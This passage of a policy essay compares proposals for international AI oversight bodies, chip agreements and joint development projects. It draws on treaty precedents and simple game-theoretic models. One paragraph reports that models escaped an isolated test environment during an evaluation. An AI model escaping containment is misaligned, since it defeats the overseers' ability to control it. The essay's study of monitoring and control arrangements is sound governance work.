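The NPT also illustrates how an early lead can give states bargaining power. It allowed the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A treaty that capped future training runs could similarly favor the countries and companies that already have a considerable lead.

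The ozone treaties better support Segerie's point that states can sign first and settle the technical details afterwards. The Vienna Convention committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals roughly in half by 1999, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out. But the first agreement contained no red line, and the later ones did not create international inspectors. Countries report their own figures to a secretariat, and a committee deals with those that miss their targets.

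The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to what he wants, although its negotiators put the ban and the inspectorate in one text instead of settling the ban first. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in April 1997, on the day the ban took effect. This seems a better model for AI than two agreements in sequence, because each state knew before it made its promise how others would check it.

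States have also tried agreeing to a ban first and leaving inspections for later. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without an inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, and the treaty still has none. Segerie himself says that states are unlikely to respect red lines that nobody verifies. If governments agree on red lines first and treat that as enough, they may never set up the agency.

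His European example is also inexact. The European Commission formally established the EU's AI Office in January 2024, after negotiators had reached a political deal on the AI Act but before the European Parliament's final vote, whereas he writes that the office was founded after the Act passed. He is right that much of the technical detail came later, but the EU already had courts, a civil service and the power to fine companies, none of which a new global treaty would have.

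### Certification as a reason to join

A treaty that only prohibits things needs some other incentive for hesitant states to join. Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed one in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies or individual AI systems. A government would earn the certificate by regulating its developers to an agreed minimum standard.

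States would need the certificate to trade freely with certified states. Certified states would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. Haydn Belfield's proposal, which the Future of Life Institute supported with a grant, relies on similar pressure through chip imports.

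Aviation has a comparable arrangement. The American aviation regulator assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly, and the airlines of a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. When the regulator downgraded India in January 2014, it was judging India's oversight, not the safety of any one airline. India hired more inspectors and regained its higher rating in April 2015. Its airlines wanted access to the American market, so they had strong reason to want their government to regulate them better.

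Trager and his colleagues hope for the same effect in AI. An exporter in an uncertified country would lose customers and press its government to qualify. Each new member would enlarge the market closed to outsiders, so staying out would become more expensive. Access to that market is a club benefit that members can offer without building a joint project. They also do not have to share model weights or training methods, so certification is less likely than a shared laboratory to spread dangerous capability among its members.

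The incentive depends on who has already joined. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this by describing the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

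Now suppose a state that holds back is certified and can impose a trade loss of c on one that races. Racing alone then yields 4 − c. If c is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 that each state gets from mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. But if both are already racing, neither is certified and nobody imposes the loss. A state that stopped on its own would go from 2 to 0. Certification can therefore sustain an agreement but cannot start one, so something else has to bring in a first group large enough that being excluded from trade with it would hurt.

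Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing also raises the winner's risk of disaster, including war and loss of control over AI, and might not bring the winner the domination it hopes for. If racing alone is therefore worth less than mutual restraint, the agreement needs no trade penalty to stay stable. Each state would still need to believe that the other was holding back, and governments that expect AI to deliver military supremacy are unlikely to see the payoffs this way.

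For a medium-sized exporter, the threat of losing access to American, European and Japanese customers would be serious. The United States and China would be harder to pressure, because each is such a large market and supplier that a ban on its AI-related goods would badly hurt the states imposing it. If either stayed out, many other states might decide that they could not afford to join. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, but customs officers can identify a drum of refrigerant. They would have much more trouble identifying a car part designed with the help of an uncertified model, and most car parts might soon be designed that way.

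The scheme also covers only civilian AI. A government could regulate its companies well enough to earn a certificate while its armed forces trained a frontier model in secret. Other members would need separate inspections to find out what the government itself was doing.

### Enforcement, agreement and speed

The IAEA and the OPCW can find a violation without being able to stop it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, examines how both bodies handled three difficult cases. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The sanctions that followed led to a deal, in effect from 2016, under which Iran reduced its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned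 that September.

The OPCW has stronger formal powers. It can send inspectors to any member state, with only 12 hours' notice for a "challenge inspection", but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. In 2021 the OPCW found Syria in violation and suspended some of its privileges, but Russia's support for Syria prevented tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote later that year.

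Afina and Lewis judge the IAEA more favorably. They call its inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to reverse several violations, though not North Korea's. The two accounts are compatible because inspectors gave governments good information about most countries, but the outcome depended on what the major powers wanted to do with it.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear technology. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's main enrichment site in August 2002 and the Security Council's first sanctions in December 2006. A developer can complete a frontier training run in months, so an AI agency that followed the same procedure would report on a model only after it had been trained, and perhaps after its successor had been trained too.

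Supporters of putting oversight first can fairly reply that a joint project would have the same problem. Wasil discusses the investor Ian Hogarth's "Island model", in which researchers would work on superintelligence only in one highly secure international laboratory. If inspectors found an unauthorised project elsewhere, the members would have to act, but they would have no more power over a determined nuclear-armed state than the Security Council has. The IAEA cases do suggest that penalties should not depend on a body in which the offender or its friends have a veto. Certification has an advantage here because each member would apply the trade restrictions under its own law.

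Wasil also thinks that agreements weaken as governments and their interests change. He would use the time agreements provide for research on controlling advanced AI, and he suggests that Hogarth's laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do it. On this view, a state that puts oversight first may still want a joint laboratory eventually, because the treaty could otherwise lapse before researchers learn how to control advanced AI.

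Other critics doubt that states would agree to strict limits. Afina and Lewis argued in June 2023 that the decisive difference between AI and nuclear weapons was that everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and feared that talk of one drew attention away from harms already happening. They also argued that software is too hard to contain for IAEA-style inspections to work. They preferred staged approval of AI products, like the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines, and an international body to gather evidence, like the UN's climate panel. They would still regulate before considering anything like a joint project, but with much milder rules than Segerie wants.

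Their point about evidence has weakened since then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation. Segerie also reports that France has since persuaded the UN Security Council to treat loss of control over AI for the first time as a matter of international peace and security. But no disaster comparable to Hiroshima has occurred, and evidence does not always convince officials. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie recalls that when he met ministers' advisers after the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, some asked him whether it was just hype.

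The ozone treaties show that states do not always need a catastrophe, or even settled science, to agree on limits. They signed the Vienna Convention two months before scientists published the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and agreed to the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. But they were giving up chemicals that a few companies made and that industry expected to replace. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, and governments that think it will decide wars and economic growth will want much better evidence before they give it up.

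Speed is also a problem. The IAEA was founded about four years after Eisenhower's speech. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. Meanwhile, Segerie notes that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research and development at the start of 2026 to leading 26% of it. Standards written for one generation of models could be out of date before every signatory had ratified them.

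One remedy is to let members tighten a rule without negotiating a new treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them after six months without further ratification. An AI treaty could let members lower a ceiling on training computation in the same way, and would probably have to as algorithms improved. But the leading countries might hesitate to sign if others could later outvote them on the limits on their companies.

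Governments could also found the agency before they agree on the red lines, just as the IAEA came before the NPT. The new agency's first task would be to develop inspection methods, so that governments would have trained staff and tested equipment ready if an incident suddenly made a stricter agreement possible. This sequence would require much less initial agreement than Segerie's.

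## Proposals that tie the two together

An oversight agency founded early still has to persuade states to admit its inspectors. Several proposals would do this by linking the agency to a joint project. In most of them, a state that accepts the rules gets access to advanced AI or to the chips needed to build it.

### Access in return for rules

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, including Trager and Brundage, suggests such a bargain. Countries that joined a governance regime could become members of the Frontier AI Collaborative and use its safe technology. In exchange, they might have to regulate their developers more strictly or restrict military AI. The paper presents this idea as more speculative than the Collaborative's other purpose, bringing useful AI to countries that companies serve badly.

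Their worries about security lead them to the same condition. The most powerful models are likely to be easy to copy and dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A Collaborative that shared them with a broad coalition might spread dangerous systems around the world. Outsiders could imitate a widely used model, or steal its weights while they are being sent to users. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that already take part in a governance regime.

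A state that takes this offer accepts rules first and gets technology afterwards. But the Collaborative must have something worth offering before any state will accept rules in return. It might not have to train its own models, because it could buy access from existing companies and pass it on. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poorer countries. Buying access would make the reward available much sooner than setting up a new laboratory, but the reward would be worth little if states could buy the same access themselves.

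The reward would also appeal to some states more than others. Ho and his co-authors doubt that access alone would do much for the poorest countries, which also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use AI. The United States and China already have frontier models. The reward is probably most attractive to countries in between, which have the industry to use a frontier model but no company that can build one.

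*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also warns that friendly countries may form a small governance club because it can make decisions easily, and then find it harder to enlist others. The warning is about clubs that make rules, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to a joint laboratory, whose founders have investments and secrets to protect when new members apply. Ho and his co-authors still think that urgent risks may need a quick response from a few frontier states, and that broad membership matters more where long-term agreement is important.

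### Belfield's agency, chip agreement and partnership

Belfield (2024) develops the idea in much more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He starts with national laws that would require companies to notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model from theft, report how they use large data centres and submit to safety tests. He adds three international institutions. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. The third institution would be a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies trained frontier models together.

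Belfield divides the path to each of the three institutions into phases but sets no shared timeline, so phase 2 of one might happen years before phase 2 of another.

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes test the next generation of models | Governments give each advanced chip an ID and track it in a registry | Allies agree on a pilot project and order chips in advance |
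| 2 | The institutes share data and run tests together | Sellers record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks | The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model |
| 3 | Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits | Chips carry security features, such as location checks | If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and model |
| 4 | The agency begins monitoring compliance, partly by remote methods | Members withhold chips from states outside the agency | Remaining private and national projects join |
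| 5 | Auditors try out inspections of the largest data centres | None | The partnership makes monitoring agreements with adversaries |

Belfield proposed in September 2024 that the new agency start with what governments were already doing, such as testing models and holding summits, and add inspections last, as the IAEA did with comprehensive inspections. His plan also built on an American executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

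The chip agreement is meant to give the agency some force. Belfield argues that states cannot get around it by stockpiling, because chips fall behind within years or even months and a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have to cooperate. The controls would also leave most of the electronics industry alone, since they would cover about one in 400,000 of the chips produced.

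Some of the security features would also be useful to a joint project. An inspector could check where a chip is by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply, which takes slightly longer if someone has moved the chip from Europe to China. Under "multiparty control", chips would start a training run only after every party had approved it. Belfield places these features third because engineers still have to develop them and build them into new chips.

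He expects critics to object that denying chips to some countries encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and methods that need less computing power. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent an agreement that lets other countries decide whether their regulation is good enough, much as critics of the NPT resent its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He replies that export controls already create these problems, and that under his agreement a state would at least know what it had to do to get the chips.

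The partnership would follow the model of the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share costs and receive different levels of access. Its clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield thinks formal voting is unlikely. The United States would consult its partners and then decide, and a partner that disagreed could object or leave. Allies would have much less power than under MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, which gives them shares and votes, but Belfield thinks they would have some leverage because the United States needs their chips, talent and energy.

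In phase 4, the partnership would absorb its competitors without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, then offer them to others a generation later. Other companies could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's. This could reduce the number of frontier projects among the allies from perhaps four to one. Belfield acknowledges that it would concentrate power and might stifle different approaches to building AI.

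### Different orders for allies and rivals

Belfield's scheme sets a different order of steps for allies than for rivals. Japan, for example, might have to join the Secure Chips Agreement before it could join the partnership. It would adopt the agency's safeguards and track its chips before getting access to the joint model, which would be close to putting oversight first.

Belfield leaves open how much oversight would have to be in place before the partnership began. He says only that joining the chip agreement "might be a condition", and the agreement develops over four phases. If allies had to wait for the fourth phase, the agency would already be judging compliance when the partnership began. If the first phase were enough, the partners could train a frontier model with little more than a registry of chips in place.

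For China, the order would be nearly the opposite, with joint development coming first. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because China objects to the export controls. The allies would build the partnership, increase their lead and bring in the remaining Western projects before negotiating monitoring agreements with their adversaries.

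Belfield argues that the chip agreement offers China a way to loosen today's restrictions if it can give verifiable assurances. But he also writes that the agreement and the partnership would together continue and deepen the policy of keeping China from competing at the frontier. China would also not belong to the agency judging its compliance. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to doubt that the chips would ever arrive.

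The partnership would mainly offer rivals reassurance. Its members would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this with China, along with edited results of safety tests. Belfield also thinks a leader would find it harder to plan a surprise attack using AI if allies and companies had to take part. Consolidation helps with reassurance because inspectors could check one large project more easily than several competing ones. But rivals would still worry most that the project might succeed.

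### Belfield's ranking of projects

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a project run by one government. He ranks the three on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
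| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are his own judgement, and he notes that specialists in AI governance have not reached a consensus. He ranks the allied project first on five properties because he expects several decision-makers to be more cautious than one, and he expects a large lead to reduce the pressure to hurry. He ranks it second on security, since admitting allies gives spies more people to target, and last on feasibility.

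The ranks don't measure the size of the differences, so adding them up would be a mistake. A small improvement in legitimacy may not make up for a much lower chance that the project happens at all. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" also depend on how China sees a project in which Washington makes the final decisions, and China might see little difference between that and a national project.

Belfield's comparison leaves out any alternative without a frontier project, and that omission matters more for the dispute over order. Belfield asks which Western project would be best, assuming one of them is going to develop advanced AI. A supporter of red lines could agree with every ranking in the table and still want the rules in force before any of the three projects went further.

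### Pooling chips

States could also pool the chips while leaving the developers separate. A company would send its staff and code to a shared data centre, train its model there and keep the result. The member states could monitor the training and cut the power, but they would not have to share the company's methods with one another. This would limit the spread of know-how, although whoever ran the data centre might still be able to steal the model's weights. Rival companies using the data centre could also still race each other unless the member states limited what they trained.

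The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes a new international organisation that would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, beginning with existing large training centres. Nobody could do AI research above a set amount of computation anywhere else. The organisation would also develop safe models, which states would run on its chips for approved purposes. In its early years it would therefore be both a joint development project and an oversight body. Later it would return more computing power to the states and mainly monitor how they used it.

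The models run on the organisation's hardware, so it could withdraw them from a state that broke the rules. A state would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor breach and to all advanced models for a serious one. For the most serious breaches, the organisation would reduce the state's access to computing power in general. More severe penalties would need more votes.

The member states would have a separate means of enforcement to protect them if someone captured the organisation itself. A minority of perhaps 30% could shut down computing facilities remotely, so a large coalition could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre with missiles, and the sites would be far from cities to limit casualties. Such an attack could easily start a war between nuclear-armed states.

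Starting the scheme is just as hard. The United States owns far more of the chips than anyone else, so it would have to give up the most control before it knew whether the organisation worked. The plan therefore proposes that Britain, France and other European states form an open coalition, then warn in advance that they may respond forcefully if anyone develops very advanced AI outside a cooperative framework. Its author is uncertain whether this would do more good than harm. He also fears that a coalition with a strong lead might close itself to others, a concern close to the warning about early clubs.

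### A convention triggered by a threshold

Forethought has proposed that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI is close to causing an "intelligence explosion", a period in which technology advances far faster than it does now. A panel of experts would decide when that point had arrived, guided by measures such as AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the month, governments would draft treaties on AI and on the problems it might suddenly create, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space.

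Other countries could send delegates to the talks if they verifiably paused as well and did not steal model weights or commit other aggression. This reward for restraint is modest, because the United States would probably still make the final decisions. Forethought compares the arrangement to the founding of the United Nations, when countries that had joined the war against the Axis could become members but the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

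The convention starts with a rule but might lead to a joint project. One objection is that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. Forethought replies that the delegates could agree to continue AI development only through an international collaboration, which would give other countries a way to enforce the terms. In the introduction to its series on joint projects, Forethought also writes that the convention could make an international AGI project more likely.

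The panel would have to act at the right time. If it acted too early, governments would not believe that anything unusual was about to happen. If it acted too late, AI might already be dangerous, or one country might be so far ahead that others could no longer influence it by threatening to steal its models or withhold equipment. Forethought thinks the plan suits a change that takes months or a few years. If AI advanced within days, the delegates might arrive after the important events. A reader of the proposal raised the opposite problem, that countries might make large concessions because they never expected the threshold to come.

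A month is very little time to draft so many treaties, and negotiators could not also use it to work out how to verify the pause, because inspectors would need access, equipment and an agreed definition of frontier development before the panel made its announcement. Forethought expects a planned convention to encourage governments to do much of the work beforehand, as drafters of a new constitution often do. If so, the preparation might matter more than the month of talks.

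### Who has to keep their promise first

A conditional offer sets the order for the state that receives it, which must accept the rules before it gets the benefit. The parties still have to decide who takes the first risk. Suppose India let inspectors into its data centres in January in return for a promise of the partnership's next model in December. By then the partnership's members would have learned a lot about India's facilities, and they could still refuse to deliver the model. If they handed over the model's weights in January, India could keep a copy and expel the inspectors.

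The parties can reduce this risk by making small, repeated exchanges. India could use the model over the internet for as long as inspections continued, and either side could stop without having lost much. Belfield allows for such access, but he also considers sending the weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which could keep copies. Supplying chips falls between online access and sharing weights, because a state can keep the chips it has but will soon need new ones.

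Small steps do not help with commitments that are large and hard to reverse, such as merging frontier companies or moving most of a country's chips under international control. A treaty can avoid promising a joint project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. No state would have to wait for a share in a future laboratory, but each would still need proof that the others had stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

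The leader is usually in the best position to go first because it can best withstand being cheated. If the United States were six months ahead and paused for a month while a rival secretly continued, it would still be about five months ahead. With a lead of only a few weeks, it could lose first place during the same pause. This is why Forethought's plan depends on a lead of well over a month.

Belfield's partnership would give the United States a larger lead, which would make concessions to China safer to offer but less necessary. Supporters of oversight-first can reasonably argue that China should not be asked to wait for terms that its rivals will have less reason to grant each year. But if oversight came first, the United States might refuse to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres while the race was still close.

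## What formal models say about joining and bargaining

Economists and political scientists modeled such standoffs long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Most of their models describe climate agreements or arms control, where states also have to decide whether to join, what terms to accept and whether to believe one another. A model only shows what follows from its assumptions, and some of these assumptions fit frontier AI badly. But much of the dispute over order rests on claims about incentives, and a model can show whether those claims are logically consistent.

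### Free riding and the club benefit

A state can benefit from an agreement it never signed. If the United States and China stopped training dangerous models, Brazil would be safer whether or not it had promised anything. Economists call this free riding, and it gives every state a reason to leave restraint to others.

An example with invented numbers shows the temptation to defect. Suppose each of five identical states gives up 5 by restraining its AI development, and each state's restraint is worth 2 to every state, including itself. If all five comply, each receives 10 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 5. A state that defects while the other four comply receives 8 and gives up nothing. Each would get 0 without an agreement, so all five gain from having one, but each would gain more if only the other four complied.

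Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out the general form of this problem. In their model, countries first decide separately whether to sign. The signatories then act as a single player, while each of the other countries acts in its own interest. An agreement is profitable if every member does better than it would with no cooperation. It is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The agreement among all five states in the example is profitable but unstable.

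Under these rules, membership in the example would fall to three. Three signatories still find restraint worthwhile, because each act of restraint takes 5 from the state that restrains itself and gives the three members 6 in total. Two signatories would give up restraint, because each act would give them only 4 in total. A state that left a group of three would therefore end the agreement and get 0 instead of 1, so it stays. The three members get 1 each and the two outsiders get 6 each, so every state would prefer to be an outsider if the agreement survived.

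Carraro and Siniscalco report that stable coalitions are generally small. The economists Hoel and de Zeeuw summarise a discouraging result that Scott Barrett published in 1994, that stable coalitions are large only when there is little to gain from cooperation. The same is true of the five states. If each state lost 9 by restraining itself instead of 5, all five would stay, because the agreement would end if any one left, but each state's net gain would be only 1.

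One remedy is to link the unstable agreement to a club benefit, something that members want and outsiders cannot have. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, modelled an environmental treaty that was unstable by itself but became stable once negotiators linked it to joint research. If outsiders can easily use the research results, the link gives them no reason to join.

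Suppose the five states also run a joint AI project, and access to it is worth 4 to each of them. The table shows what happens under different arrangements if each defector assumes the other four will keep complying.

| Arrangement | Payoff from complying | Payoff from defecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint only | 5 | 8 |
| Club benefit of 4, all of it withdrawable | 9 | 8 |
| Club benefit of 4, two-thirds already handed over | 9 | 10.7 |
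| No club benefit, but a penalty of 4 for defectors | 5 | 4 |

The joint project makes complying the better choice as long as the members can withdraw the whole benefit from a defector. Without that benefit, defecting is worth 3 more than complying, so the members have to be able to withdraw more than 3. They can therefore provide less than a quarter of the project's value in a form that a defector could keep. If two-thirds of the value is knowledge that the defector already has, it keeps about 2.7 after leaving, and defecting is again the better choice. A joint project that gives members online access to its models could stay within the one-quarter limit much more easily than one that sends them the weights and trains their engineers.

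A penalty works in the same way. Any penalty above 3, such as the denial of chips under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would make defection worth less than 5. States that begin with oversight can therefore solve the free-riding problem without a joint project. In this simple model, the order does not affect a state's incentive to comply, as long as the members can take away a benefit or impose a penalty worth more than 3.

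However, withholding a benefit is usually easier than imposing a penalty. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that credible threats are hard to design because some countries may lose from carrying out the sanctions. A government that denies chips to a large customer, for example, reduces its own companies' sales. But if the members of a joint project stop serving a defector, they lose little and may even have more computing power for themselves. This gives joint-first some advantage, though only for benefits that the members have not already handed over.

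A difference between research on clean technology and research on frontier AI also weakens the comparison. A better solar panel makes it cheaper to cut emissions, so a country that has learned to build one has less reason to leave the treaty, whereas a better method of training AI makes it more tempting to break a ceiling on training. The joint project might therefore raise the gain from defecting above 3 while offering 4 for complying. A project that shared medical discoveries or safety tools would avoid much of this problem, though it might attract fewer members.

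Later work on climate shows that the linkage can succeed without such a strict separation between members and outsiders, but only under certain conditions. In *An Evolutionary Game Approach in International Environmental Agreements with R&D Investment*, Biancardi and Villani (2019) let cooperating countries share the cost of green research and avoid duplicating it, while other countries pay the full cost of their own. They found conditions under which an agreement among all countries is stable. The equivalent savings in AI would come from building one very large data centre instead of several, and would matter most to states that could not afford their own.

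The United States is a harder case. *Back to Kyoto?*, by Buchner, Cersosimo and colleagues, examined whether linking the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to research cooperation could bring the United States back after it rejected the protocol. This approach is difficult to use on a technological leader because other countries may want its research more than it wants theirs. Washington might not take seriously a threat to exclude it from a joint AI laboratory, because the other countries would lose the world's most capable developers.

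The example leaves out this difference because its states are identical. The access that Ho and his co-authors would offer in exchange for regulation might be worth 4 to South Korea and almost nothing to the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion by Dennis and others that leading states may still like benefit sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. That would give these states a reason to sell AI abroad, but it is less clear why they would need to accept limits at home to do so.

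The free-riding result also depends on how a state expects the others to respond if it leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the rest of the coalition stays together. If one departure ended the whole agreement, a state that left the group of five would get 0 instead of 8, which would be reason enough to comply. Such a collapse is fairly realistic if the United States or China leaves, since neither is likely to hold back for long after the other has openly resumed. It is much less realistic if a country like Brazil leaves, because its departure would change little. Free riding is therefore mainly a problem of getting the middle powers to join and stay, while the two leaders have more reason to worry about secret cheating.

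### Starting small and admitting others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that many international organisations start with far fewer members than they hope to have and expand over time. They argue that this can be a rational design, because a small, committed group can agree on more at the start, and states that join later have to accept what it has agreed.

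In a simple example, five governments are negotiating a limit on frontier training, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. The strictest limits they would accept are 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2. If all five have to agree at the start, the limit will be 2. If the three strictest governments begin alone, they can agree on 7. The other two can then join only if they accept 7, and under a rule of unanimity they cannot relax the limit later without the founders' consent. They may refuse, since 7 is far stricter than they wanted, so the founders need a reward or penalty large enough to make up the difference.

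Unanimity also lets the newcomers block any tightening of the rules. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether cooperation in the world trade system, where members decide by consensus, becomes less effective as more states join. Members of an AI treaty would have to lower its ceiling on computation as algorithms improved, so the founders would need to settle the amendment rules before admitting reluctant states.

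This argument for a small start supports both orders about equally. A few friendly governments could begin by inspecting one another's data centres or by building a joint laboratory. In either case, it matters whether the committed states are also the capable ones. If the three strictest governments had no frontier developer among them, their limit of 7 would restrain nobody close to building dangerous AI. Supporters of a climate treaty can accept a slow start because every country's emissions count, but a large share of frontier training takes place in two countries.

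The founders of a laboratory might also stop wanting new members. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) describe a case in which each member's payoff first rises as members join, then falls. Joint research lets members produce more cheaply than their competitors, but they lose this advantage as more countries share the technology. The founders may then do best by turning away countries that would like to join, while other countries stay out by choice.

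This should worry joint-first supporters who want worldwide rules. The states that the founders turned away would have accepted the founders' rules in exchange for membership, and that would have made the world safer. But the founders would weigh that gain in safety against lost profits and influence. Russia's late entry to the space station shows that an existing project can admit a former rival, but a space station gives its partners much less of a competitive advantage than frontier AI would.

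Excluded states might also form a club of their own. When Carraro and Siniscalco allow for more than one agreement, several coalitions generally form. In one of their examples, 15 identical countries divide into groups of nine and six. They suggest that the world should perhaps aim for two or more environmental agreements instead of one, though they call this conclusion very preliminary. Two climate coalitions can both cut emissions without hindering each other, but two coalitions that each had a frontier AI project would probably race.

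### Bargaining over the terms

States that want to cooperate still have to agree on who gets what. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement between a leader and a laggard in AI would create benefits worth a total of 100. If the talks fail, the leader expects to get 60 and the laggard 20. Cooperation therefore adds 20 to the 80 they would have without it. If they split that gain equally, the leader gets 70 and the laggard 30. The equal split assumes that both sides bargain equally well and can wait equally long.

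If they race for another year and the leader pulls further ahead, its outside option might rise to 75 and the laggard's fall to 5. The agreement still adds 20, but an equal split of that gain now gives the leader 85 and the laggard 15. By waiting, the leader has gained 15 at the laggard's expense. The laggard therefore has reason to want a deal now, and will take the leader's delay as a sign of bad faith even if the leader intends to sign eventually.

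The leader has less reason to wait if the race itself is dangerous. Suppose the extra year might end in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. The leader would then prefer 70 now to waiting for 85 only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 18%. That is a high threshold for a single year, so a leader could take the risk seriously and still delay.

The laggard could offer the leader concessions to agree now rather than wait. If the chance of catastrophe during the year is 10%, waiting is worth 76.5 to the leader on average and 13.5 to the laggard. Any deal today that gives the leader between 76.5 and 86.5 makes both better off. An early agreement is therefore possible, but the laggard has to compensate the leader for the lead it expects to have next year as well as the one it has now. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly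 suggests that if a leading state has no interest in an equal treaty, the laggard could offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader.

The same work also examines when a leader would join without any concessions, treating the decision as a choice between cooperating and gambling on winning. It finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may prefer the treaty. In a simplified version, cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the race ends in catastrophe whoever is ahead, the leader has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an 80% chance of winning. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, and the leader joins. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out. The decision depends on quantities that governments can only guess at, and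 the leader is likely to guess more optimistically than the others.

Even a good deal may not last if development continues after the states sign it. In the earlier example, a leader that agreed to 80 and kept moving ahead could ask for more a year later, because new talks would now give it 85. The laggard would expect this, so it would hesitate to give up anything valuable in return for the leader's promise.

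A freeze on frontier development would help by holding the outside options at 60 and 20, so neither side could demand better terms simply because time had passed. But the leader would give up the 15 it expected to gain by racing. If the freeze covered only large training runs, it could move the terms in the laggard's favour. The laggard might go on building chip factories, studying algorithms or stealing secrets until the outside options were 50 and 30, and an equal split would then give the leader only 60. The United States could reasonably demand that a freeze also cover these activities, though some of them would be very hard to check.

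In bargaining, the main difference between the two orders is whether the balance of power shifts before the terms are set. A joint project among allies would improve what they could get without a deal and worsen what China could get, so the allies could expect better terms in later talks. Rules that included a freeze would fix the terms near today's balance. A government's preference may therefore depend mostly on whether it expects to gain or lose ground. Timing also matters within a joint project, because smaller partners have the most influence before they contribute their money and knowledge. A partner that supplies something the project needs every year, such as chipmaking equipment, keeps more of its influence.

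Agreement would be easier if both sides came to see racing as more dangerous. If each outside option fell by a quarter, to 45 and 15, the agreement would add 40 instead of 20, and the equal split would be 65 and 35. The leader would get a slightly worse deal but would lose twice as much if the talks failed. This gives some support to the view that evidence of danger should come before either institution.

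### Holding out for a better deal

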